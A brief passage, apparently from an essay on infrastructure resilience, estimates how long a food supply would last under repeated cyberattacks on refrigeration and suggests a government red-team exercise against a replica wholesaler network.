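The two waves of refrigerator attacks in 2026 came about three weeks apart, possibly from different attackers. If attacks on a whole food supply came at that interval and repairs took 28 days, as in Nevada, A would be 0.43 and the stock would last about 11 months. That estimate combines two unrelated cases, so it is little more than a guess. A government could get a better estimate by building a copy of a wholesaler's network, having a skilled team attack it repeatedly with the best available AI, and counting the days until it fails.
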